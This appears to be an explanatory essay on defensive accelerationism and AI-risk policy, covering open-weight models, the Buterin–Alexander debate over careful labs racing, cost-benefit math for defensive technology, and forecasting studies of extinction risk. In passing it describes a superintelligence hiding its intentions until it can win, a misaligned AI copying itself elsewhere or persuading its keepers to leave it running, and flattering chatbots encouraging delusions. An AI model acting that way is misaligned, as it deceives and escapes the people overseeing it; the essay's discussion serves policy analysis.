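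He is not very worried about an open-weight model taking over the world. Closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years. If companies learn to make them safe, they will have that long to warn everyone and prepare before an open-weight model reaches the same level. In 2016 he opposed OpenAI's original plan to share its work, because he thought anyone with the algorithm could do frontier research. Since then it has become clear that progress needs enormous computing power, so most people who download a model can use it but cannot improve it much.

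Alexander worries more about misuse by people, but he would still wait for a serious incident before demanding action. He thinks societies are much more willing to react to disasters than to prepare for them, so campaigners should demand action in advance only if acting after the first serious incident would be too late. Waiting would be foolish with a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Criminals who use AI for hacking might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would respond long before the internet collapsed. He expects something similar with bioterrorism, because AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He predicts that governments will panic and impose bans after the first AI-assisted anthrax deaths.

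Alexander acknowledges a weakness in this argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. But he expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking alone would alarm governments.

Since nobody can recall a published model, his plan works only if governments act before anyone releases one capable of a true catastrophe. The record of responses to past disasters is also mixed. Alexander cites Covid as an example of society responding strongly after the event, but Yudkowsky complained that even Covid did not lead governments to end gain-of-function research. Public fear of hacking might also lead governments to ban the wrong thing, such as tools that defenders use to find bugs.

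Readers who accept all these facts can still disagree about open weights, depending on what they fear most. In the invented example above, the safe number of owners was 10,000 when the central authority had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would accept about 100,000 owners, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would accept only about 1,000.

Whether to publish a model also depends on the kind of misuse it allows. A model that is good at finding software flaws also helps the people who repair them, so a person who fears monopoly has a reasonable case for publishing it. If a model could guide a beginner through making a contagious virus, publishing it would be much harder to defend, because one attack might kill millions before vaccines reached people. If AI turned out to be less capable than either camp expects, the ordinary benefits of cheap, private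 and adaptable software would favour publishing.

Concern about concentrated power is one of the few things d/acc shares with e/acc. In April 2026, Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, founder of the computing company Extropic and the person behind the Beff Jezos account. According to a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), they discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, the risks of concentrated power, and how open source affects who benefits.

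### Should careful companies try to stay ahead?

In the autumn of 2026, Buterin and Alexander argued about closed models. Suppose a company believes that superintelligence could kill everyone, but expects less careful rivals to build it anyway. The company could stop or try to build it first.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander defended trying to reach advanced AI first. He rejects the view he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. Under this view, companies that take alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend) seriously must stop even if others will race on. Their employees, including those who work on safety, should resign. Countries that share the concern should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if rivals such as China continue.

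Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Alexander, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. The best option is a worldwide pause, which Alexander calls Plan A.
2. A worldwide pause probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C, in which AI development continues without one.
3. People should therefore work for Plan A while preparing for Plan C.
4. If careful companies stopped and their staff resigned, they would ruin Plan C for the sake of a better chance at Plan A.
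5. They might not even improve that chance.

On this account, SURA makes sense only for people who also hold some combination of other beliefs. They might think that alignment is almost hopeless in a race, that building such a machine is wrong whatever the consequences, that racing uses up valuable time, or that resignations help bring about a pause.

In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the careful companies race and widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause and devote all their effort to making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

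Whether a careful company should join the race to build superintelligence depends on how much safer it is than its rivals and how much its entry speeds them up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless company's superintelligence has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful company's has a 30% chance. If the careful company joins the race and wins 40% of the time, the total risk falls from 50% to 42%. But if the extra competition makes every company hurry and adds ten percentage points to both risks, the total rises to 52%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

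Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander. He argues that safety takes money and time, because it may require more monitoring or a delay when something looks dangerous, so only a company with a lead and some market power can provide it. If the leaders stopped, the trailing companies would catch up and take greater risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years, so he has less reason than most to fear what the leaders are building.

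The lead may be too short to be much use. Alexander's figure of six months is the gap between closed and open-weight models, whereas Plan C depends on the gap between a careful company and its nearest careless rival. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month. If McAleese's guess about the value of a year of safety research is right, a month would cut the risk of catastrophe by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Research in the final month might be far more productive, because researchers could study the dangerous system itself and use it to help them, but a mistake in that month would also do the most harm.

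A lead can help even if it doesn't solve alignment. In early December 2026, American security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers) after advances in codebreaking. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that such unexpected AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American closed models did not have a large lead. If an open-weight model gained such a capability first, attackers would have it as soon as defenders did.

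Critics also question whether racing and stopping for good are the only options. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a company could pause, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals did not follow. Mowshowitz thinks many of the actions Alexander criticises would help both plans to some degree.

### Buterin's objection to Plan C

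Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes two schools of thought about AI's future and says he holds his own views with only medium confidence. The first school expects AI to be as important as the industrial revolution but not yet to replace everything humans do. Its members tend to think that everyone should share such an important technology. Buterin recalls how badly countries outside Europe fared in the 19th century when their opponents had industrialised and they had not.

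People in the other school believe that superintelligence powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. They also believe that, even without a takeover, AI will soon cause security problems that society needs much more time to handle. They are naturally appalled that companies that share these beliefs are building the technology at full speed.

Buterin thinks Plan C fits neither reaction. He compares it with a crude nationalist argument for American dominance in AI. Plan C is gentler and more thoughtful, but he considers the two "basically the exact same thing" in practice. The reasoning in both is that AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we should build it before the bad people do.

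Buterin's deeper objection draws on Alexander's own earlier essay, *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, which distinguishes symmetric weapons, such as violence, from asymmetric ones, such as logical debate. Symmetric weapons work equally well for good and bad people, while asymmetric ones work better for people who are right. Buterin connects this to the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C fails this test because any laboratory or country can decide that it is the trustworthy one. If several did so, each would treat the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, and the plan to win the race safely would speed it up. He blames a shift in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI circles from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, in which a small trusted group tries to win on everyone else's behalf.

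Buterin also doubts the plan's practical assumptions. According to EconoTimes, these are that people can align a powerful system, that they can separate its capabilities from what makes it safe, and that the leader can keep control under the pressure of a race. He has some sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, because they give people outside the leading companies an alternative. Some Americans call them "distillation attackers" (distillation means training one model on another's answers), but he finds it hard to take the insult seriously.

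Alexander answered that he too wants a mutual pause, and that his second choice is a pause among the careful companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one, but he rejects asking the better side to surrender when bargaining fails. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him comparing this to asking Ukraine to give up because war is evil, or asking one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

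Pace offers comparisons that lead to the opposite conclusion. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would still have good reason to arrest the militia. In another, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

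The comparisons differ in how dangerous the better side's project is. A superintelligence built by well-meaning people might kill everyone, including its builders, if it malfunctioned, whereas Ukraine's weapons would not. If alignment is fairly easy, the careful company resembles Ukraine, and the main worry is how much power it would gain. If alignment is very hard, the company resembles the second doomsday builder, and its good intentions make little difference.

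Buterin's golden rule does not settle what to do when others break it. Companies would not race if they all followed SURA, and would race fast if they all followed Plan C. But Alexander asks what a company should do once it knows others will race. Buterin could reply that companies are poor judges of this, because each has a commercial reason to believe its rivals will race.

### A model divided between countries

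Buterin then asks what he would do if he were more convinced that superintelligence was coming soon and more opposed to open weights, but kept the same moral principles. He suggests a "transparent sandbox" in which several jurisdictions each physically hold part of a model's weights, so that no single organisation would control the complete set.

Large models already run across many chips, each storing some of the parameters, so a model could in principle be divided among jurisdictions. If every part were necessary, any jurisdiction could stop the model by withdrawing its share. Many people would share control without everyone having a copy, which would make the model safer against terrorists than an open-weight release and harder to abuse than a single company's model. Buterin's wider programme also includes cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik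 Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

The sandbox would still have serious problems. Sending intermediate results between distant computers would slow the model down. Whoever trained the model might secretly keep a full copy, unless the jurisdictions had also divided the training. A country could use the model's answers to train an imitation, and a rival outside the agreement could build its own system. The power to withdraw a share would protect people from a misaligned AI only if somebody noticed the danger in time and the AI had not already copied itself elsewhere or persuaded its keepers to leave it running.

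## Does it pay only if catastrophic risk is real?

Most of what d/acc recommends, such as air filters, vaccine research and software repairs, is more ordinary than an AI model divided between countries. These measures cost money that governments and charities could spend on something else. Whether they should spend it on defence may depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

One could argue that prioritising defensive technology is worthwhile only if catastrophe is a real possibility. No accelerationist quoted so far, including Andreessen, has stated this view, but it follows fairly naturally from Andreessen's belief that markets direct technology better than planners could. If people and companies already buy all the protection that is worth its price, the only reason to pay for more is a danger they have overlooked.

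The rival view is that defensive technology is worth building whether or not catastrophic risk is real. Buterin is close to this view, since he thinks d/acc would be sound even if his fears about AI proved mostly unfounded. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a version of it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, even though they consider an AI takeover very speculative.

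### The break-even probability

Suppose a defensive programme costs C. Its ordinary benefits, B, are what it is worth even if no AI catastrophe ever threatens. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe while the programme runs, L the loss a catastrophe would cause, and e the fraction of that expected loss that the programme averts. The programme's net value is then

B + p·e·L − C

and it is worth its cost if this is above zero. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

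p = (C − B) / (e·L)

For example, suppose a programme costs $10 billion and has $4 billion of ordinary benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. All these figures are invented. The reduction in catastrophic risk must then justify the remaining $6 billion. If the programme averts 1% of the expected loss, e·L is $1 trillion and the break-even probability is 0.6%. If it averts only 0.01%, e·L is $10 billion and the break-even probability is 60%.

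| Ordinary benefits | Break-even probability if e is 1% | Break-even probability if e is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100% |
| $4 billion | 0.6% | 60% |
| $8 billion | 0.2% | 20% |
| $10 billion or more | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row of the table, the programme pays for itself even without a catastrophe to prevent, so people can support it whatever they think about AI. In the other rows, it pays for itself only if the probability of catastrophe exceeds a threshold, which ranges from less than 1% to more than 50% depending on how well the defence works.

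The size of the loss, L, also matters. If a catastrophe would cost ten times as much, every figure above zero in the table falls to a tenth of its value. Some people would set L far higher still, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. On that view, almost any probability could justify almost any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that cost-benefit calculations involving infinite losses tend to produce absurd conclusions, and a finance minister is unlikely to accept such an argument.

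### Why the most frightened may value defence least

Estimates of p and e often move in opposite directions. If AI will soon outthink every human, catastrophe is more likely, but better passwords are less likely to prevent it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the group behind *AI 2027*, illustrates this with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens. In the joke, a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case nothing will. The group thinks a hostile superintelligence would be like Mossad, and that relying on ordinary security against it amounts to saying "we'll make sure to use https", the encryption on everyday websites. The group would instead put the effort into making sure AI never wants to attack people.

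Three invented views show what this does to the case for defence, again with a loss of $100 trillion.

| View | p | e | p·e | Expected loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is unlikely and defence works fairly well | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | $50 billion |
| Catastrophe is a serious danger and defence helps a little | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | $200 billion |
| Catastrophe is almost certain and defence is nearly useless | 95% | 0.01% | 0.0095% | $9.5 billion |

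The case for defence is strongest on the middle view of the risk. Someone who is almost certain of catastrophe gets about a twentieth as much from the programme as someone with the middle view, and less than someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%.

For the pessimist, the programme is worth its cost only if the ordinary benefits are included. It averts $9.5 billion of losses, slightly less than its $10 billion cost, and the ordinary benefits add $4 billion. But $4 billion may be too high, because people have to survive to benefit from cleaner air and safer software. If the catastrophe came before any of the ordinary benefits arrived, a pessimist would have only a 5% chance of enjoying them. They would then be worth $0.2 billion, and the total of $9.7 billion would fall slightly short of the cost.

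A single p also combines routes to catastrophe that the programme may not reduce equally. Suppose someone sees a 5% chance of catastrophic misuse and a 50% chance of an AI takeover, and the programme would avert 2% of the misuse risk but only 0.01% of the takeover risk. If either catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the programme is worth $100 billion against misuse and $5 billion against takeover. This person considers takeover ten times as likely, but nearly all the programme's value comes from reducing misuse. Someone's overall estimate of doom is therefore little help in working out how much they should want to spend on defences such as air filters.

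The value of e can also change over time. The AI Futures Project accepts that ordinary controls could work while AI is close to human ability, and would give people invaluable time to find something better.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting numbers into the formula. They argue that estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are personal judgements, often differing by orders of magnitude, because there is no record of past cases like a car insurer's and no model for calculating the odds as there is in poker. A policy's effects are also uncertain, and sometimes it is unclear even whether it would help or harm. They would prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

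The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and that being very unsure of a danger is no reason to behave as if it were zero. That seems right, but it doesn't give us an estimate of p. The lack of an estimate is less of a problem because people only have to agree on whether p is above or below the break-even probability. Most people who take AI risk at all seriously could agree that p is above 0.6%, but few of them could agree that it is above 60%. If B exceeds C, they don't have to agree about p at all, so the size of the ordinary benefits matters a great deal.

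### What protection is worth in an ordinary year

Cleaner indoor air prevents colds and flu as well as pandemics. In 2000 William Fisk, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimated that healthier buildings could save the United States $6–14 billion a year by reducing respiratory infections. He projected this from a modest number of studies, and the figure does not subtract the cost of improving the buildings.

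Filters may need to prevent only a small share of sick days to pay for themselves. As an invented example, suppose they cost an office $100 per worker each year, a day's absence costs $300, and the average worker misses four days a year through infections. The filters pay for themselves if they prevent a third of a day's absence per worker each year, or about 8% of the total. Whether they prevent that much depends on how many infections people catch in the office rather than at home or on the train.

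A vaccine platform is a method that manufacturers can adapt to a new disease by changing one ingredient, such as the genetic sequence in an mRNA vaccine. Several of the main Covid vaccines used such platforms. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid vaccines of all kinds prevented about 14 million deaths in their first year of use. That benefit had nothing to do with AI, but it came from a single rare event. A platform may be worth little in most years and an enormous amount in a pandemic year, so its ordinary benefits depend on the chance of a natural pandemic.

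Insecure software causes expensive damage even without AI. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Microsoft had already released a fix for one of the flaws it used, but many organisations had not installed it.

The software engineer Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, makes a sceptic's case for this kind of defence. He compares extinction by AI to a planet-killing asteroid, which deserves somebody's attention but is too improbable to organise a civilisation's policies around. He is much more worried about cheap AI-powered hacking. Power and water companies still control equipment with protocols such as Modbus, which dates from 1979. Its designers assumed a closed network of trusted machines, so it has no encryption, and in many places anyone who can reach a device can send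 it commands. Duncan would have reason to pay for securing those systems even if he put the chance of an AI takeover at zero.

Fraud causes steadier losses. Victims reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI. If a dollar saved for a victim counts as a dollar of benefit, a programme costing $1 billion a year would have to prevent about 6% of those losses to break even. A full estimate would also subtract the inconvenience to honest customers, since a delay that stops a thief from emptying an account can also hold up the deposit on a house.

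Except for the vaccine estimate, these figures measure the size of a problem or the potential savings, not what a particular programme has achieved. They make it plausible that some defences are worth more than they cost, even in ordinary times, but they don't establish this for d/acc as a whole.

### Survive and thrive

Buterin argues more broadly in *d/acc* that the science and tools that help people survive in a given area are closely related to those that help them thrive in it. Research into why Covid lingers in some patients' bodies might help explain other diseases, including Alzheimer's. Cheap medical imaging could help treat cancers and connect brains to computers. Solar panels and batteries provide clean power in normal times and keep a village supplied if the grid fails.

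The same applies to tools for groups. Community Notes helps people agree on facts when some users are trying to mislead them, and Polis uses similar ideas to help people who are already fairly cooperative find common ground. Patients may also be more willing to share their medical records with researchers if cryptography keeps the records private.

Some of these links are much firmer than others. Solar panels already generate useful electricity, whereas the connection between lingering viruses and Alzheimer's is a hypothesis. Buterin writes that if it is true, dealing with persistent viruses "may be key to solving aging", which is a large claim to base on a hypothesis. He also doesn't estimate the monetary value of any of the benefits.

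The solar example also raises a problem for the claim that defence is worthwhile whether or not catastrophic risk is real. Households and power companies buy solar panels because they save money, and would do so without d/acc. A programme's benefits include only the panels that people would not have bought without it. So the strongest examples of ordinary benefits may be the ones that least need support. B justifies public spending only if the protection is worth its cost to society but not to the individual buyer.

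### Resilience if AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be about as important as electricity and to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. They think its benefits and dangers arise when people use it, not when a laboratory trains it, and that this gives societies many chances to intervene.

They recommend resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. This involves acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They prefer resilience to trying to establish the risks of AI in advance, which they think is too difficult. They also prefer it to relying on liability, because it is often hard to prove what caused a harm and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful inventions.

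They argue that the main defences belong outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief, because their requests look alike. An email filter can look for suspicious patterns across many messages, and a browser can block a fake bank's website. Both work whether a human or a machine wrote the email. To guard against biological weapons, they propose controlling dangerous materials and screening orders for them, which works whether or not a terrorist uses a chatbot.

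Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups, and describe three of them as "no regret" policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting the foundations of society, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the knowledge that good policy needs, for instance by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts in government
- practical measures such as early warning systems, defences against known risks, encouragement for defenders to use AI, and protection for whistleblowers.

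The fourth group includes open-weight models, more competition, wide access to AI for defenders, and several regulators instead of one. These would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue them cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

d/acc falls on both sides of this division. Their no-regret list covers much of the defensive half. The most contested part of the decentralised half is in the fourth group, where the right policy depends on how dangerous AI is. Someone can therefore accept that air filters and software repairs are worthwhile on any view of AI, and still need an estimate of p before supporting open weights.

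A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that resilience also matters for harms that are widespread but not catastrophic. It notes that few people foresaw flattering chatbots encouraging delusions, while the election manipulation that many had predicted had not appeared at the time of writing in 2025. If people predict a technology's harms this poorly, general preparedness is worth more than a defence against one expected attack.

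Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best evidence that such policies appeal to people with very different views of AI. In this joint statement, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors call many actions "sensible in any possible future world". They agree that governments should build expertise in AI, that independent auditors should examine advanced systems, and that deploying AI can help defenders respond to cyber-attacks. They also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.

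These writers disagree enormously about p, so the fact that they agree on some policies is evidence for those policies. But their agreement covers less than d/acc does. They don't discuss indoor air or vaccines, and they don't compare any policy's benefits with its cost. They also disagree about e. *AI 2027* predicts that controls other than alignment will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep working.

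The statement's forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 also looks weaker now. By September 2026, according to Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health*, AI systems had begun to contribute new knowledge in mathematics. The no-regret policies don't depend on the forecast, though. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their policies may be right for nearly the opposite reason, which is that AI is not normal and defenders therefore can't safely slow down while attackers speed up.

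### If it pays, why isn't someone already paying?

An economist might doubt this, because companies have every reason to buy better security if it saves more than it costs, and many do. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the resilience programme at its charitable foundation, accepts this point for large companies. He expects them to spend heavily on protecting themselves, so the foundation plans to concentrate on organisations with fewer resources.

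For the rest, the usual explanation is that much protection is a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay. Suppose repairing a free piece of software would cost $1 million and save each of 100,000 companies $100. The repair is worth $10 million in total, but no company will spend $1 million to save $100, and each would rather wait for another to pay. Similarly, a school pays for its air filter, but much of the benefit goes to parents who miss fewer days of work and grandparents who don't catch the flu.

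Organisations may also underinvest in their own protection. Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, observes that those most exposed to sabotage, such as energy and water companies, also have the strongest short-term reasons to connect everything to a network. Connection is cheap and raises profits. Managers put off investing in resilience because it is almost impossible to measure until somebody needs it.

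Buterin adds in *d/acc* that decentralisation makes the funding problem worse. A company can charge for a vaccine because it controls the design, and it couldn't charge much if anyone were free to copy it. He wrote in 2025 that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were proprietary. Some open-design businesses he has helped fund are succeeding, but he thinks important projects will often need lasting support from elsewhere.

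The public-goods argument explains why a worthwhile defence might go unfunded, but it doesn't show which unfunded defences are worthwhile. Many things go unfunded because they are bad ideas.

### Better uses for the money

A programme that pays for itself may still be a poor choice if the same money would do more good elsewhere. The break-even formula leaves this out because it compares the programme with keeping the money rather than with the best alternative.

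If a government could instead spend the $10 billion on a health programme worth $30 billion, the defensive programme would have to be worth more than $30 billion to be the better choice. With $4 billion of ordinary benefits and an e of 1%, the break-even probability rises from 0.6% to 2.6%. If the ordinary benefits were $12 billion, the defensive programme would still pay for itself without any catastrophe, but it would be the better choice only if p were above 1.8%. If e were 0.01%, the health programme would be the better choice even if catastrophe were certain.

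The claim that defence pays whether or not catastrophic risk is real is weaker than it sounds, because the same can be true of hundreds of projects and no government can fund them all. To justify putting defence near the top of the list, its supporters need to show either very large ordinary benefits or a real chance of catastrophe. This is easiest for cheap measures, so Buterin's complaint that $5 billion would pay for many neglected protections against disease is more persuasive than a plan for $500 billion would be.

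Narayanan and Kapoor cite the long-standing argument that governments greatly underinvest in preventing pandemics, and would be glad if fear of AI gave governments a reason to invest more. But they think it would be very harmful to relabel old risks as AI risks and then favour remedies aimed only at AI. For example, a rule about what chatbots may say would do nothing about a natural flu.

### Who chooses what to fund?

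If governments and charities steer technology, companies and campaigners will try to influence their decisions. In *d/acc*, Buterin accepts that politicians have used public goods as an excuse for heavy-handed planning, and that grants often go to projects that sound good or to insiders who are skilled at the social side of fundraising.

He proposes changing how people choose. In quadratic funding, which he helped develop, a sponsor adds to ordinary people's donations using a formula that gives more to projects with more donors, so no official picks the winners. In its basic form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project that gets $1 from each of a hundred people therefore receives $10,000, compared with $100 if one person gives the whole $100.

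Buterin concedes that this soon becomes a popularity contest. Projects have to campaign for donations, and an app that people see every day does better than obscure software that thousands of apps depend on. An alternative is to let a small group of experts decide, but that favours people who are friends with the experts.

His latest proposal, deep funding, asks jurors easier questions. People are bad at judging the total value of something. In a study he cites, they would pay about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. So jurors compare two projects at a time, judging which contributed more to a particular result and by how much. Each juror sees a small random sample of the questions. Anyone can submit an AI model that answers all of them, and the final answer is the combination of models that best fits the jurors' judgements.

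This might reduce favouritism, though somebody still has to choose the jurors and decide which result matters. It also suits software better than pandemics. A juror can see which existing programs rely on a piece of code, but can't easily compare two vaccine platforms for a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Simple purchases may be safer from capture than complex voting rules. A government that buys the same filters for every school, after an open competition between suppliers, has less room to reward its friends than one that tries to pick the vaccine company that will succeed.

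### Who was paying in 2026

Governments, AI companies and charities all committed money to defensive technology in 2026, which is some evidence that the market had left gaps. RAND, an American research organisation, argues that governments have a selfish reason to fund it, because a country that can withstand the dangers of AI may gain an advantage over one that can't.

The OpenAI Foundation had the largest plans. Zaremba wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. It expected to spend $25 billion over the coming years on resilience and on curing diseases, but did not say how it would divide the money between them. Its biological work includes protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. OpenAI had announced earlier that the biosecurity programme would cover both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks, so the same spending should bring ordinary benefits and reduce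 the risk of catastrophe.

In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyber defence, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort*. The commitment consists of subsidised tools, training and technical support for water utilities, electricity grids, local governments, community banks and non-profits. On the public-goods argument, organisations like these are likely to be short of protection.

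In October the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) put the lab's backing at up to £300 million. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that only £100 million of that was public money. OpenAI and Anthropic were to provide up to £200 million between them in computing credits, access to models and technical help. The government gave no start date and did not say how many years its £100 million would cover, so the lab's annual budget was still unclear.

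Smaller sums went to research. The Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to study whether AI systems' scores on biology tests reflect what they can do in a real laboratory (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*). The answer would help people estimate p, even if it didn't directly make anyone safer.

Most of these funders cite dangers from AI, so their spending doesn't show that anyone would pay for the ordinary benefits alone. The clearest exception is the OpenAI Foundation's grants for open health data, worth more than $125 million. Mahajan and Trefethen justify the grants by arguing that the data could help treat disease, and that some valuable datasets may never be created because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them.

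The list of donors also gives some support to the worry about capture. AI companies are helping to create the danger, deciding which defences to support, and supplying the tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* uses the phrase "defensive acceleration" for a programme that gives approved developers and American government partners access to one of the company's models. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and they draw the recipient towards its products. A water utility that accepts OpenAI's subsidised tools may be much safer this year, but its defence will depend on a single company until the subsidy ends. It will then have to pay the full price or start again with another supplier.

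## How each side weighs the evidence about AI risk

The value of a defensive programme beyond its ordinary benefits depends on p, the probability of catastrophe, about which informed people disagree enormously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Buterin's estimate is 10%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. CBS News covered his warning in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano then said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

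Nobody has measured these probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, gives 10–20% but told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him and adds that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control to others, so two people with different numbers may be answering different questions. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has tried to put the same questions to both sides.

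### The tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and involved 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants made forecasts, explained their reasons and could earn money by persuading others.

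The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts gave a 3% chance that it would cause extinction, compared with 0.38% among superforecasters. Months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants.

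Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where fear of AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to do the same for pandemics and nuclear war, so each answer may partly reflect a general sense of how dangerous the world is.

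The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An institute employee, replying to a reader, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect. Even if they were, the effect is a reason not to read much into the difference between 0.1% and 0.4%.

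By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more badly. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives little support for concluding that the experts are also more reliable about extinction. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts had been more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and carbon capture. Individuals who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly.

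### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller and more intensive study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

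At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Some of this small change came from outside the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they had done so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4 came out.

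Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is possible does not explain it either, because both groups put the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at around 90%. They differed about what would happen next. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%.

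The definition of catastrophe also kept the sceptics' estimate low. It required either extinction or a collapse severe enough to leave, for example, fewer than a million people alive for a million years. When the institute asked about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the median sceptic's answer rose to 1%. Neither definition would cover a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to machines, although many people who worry about AI fear that outcome.

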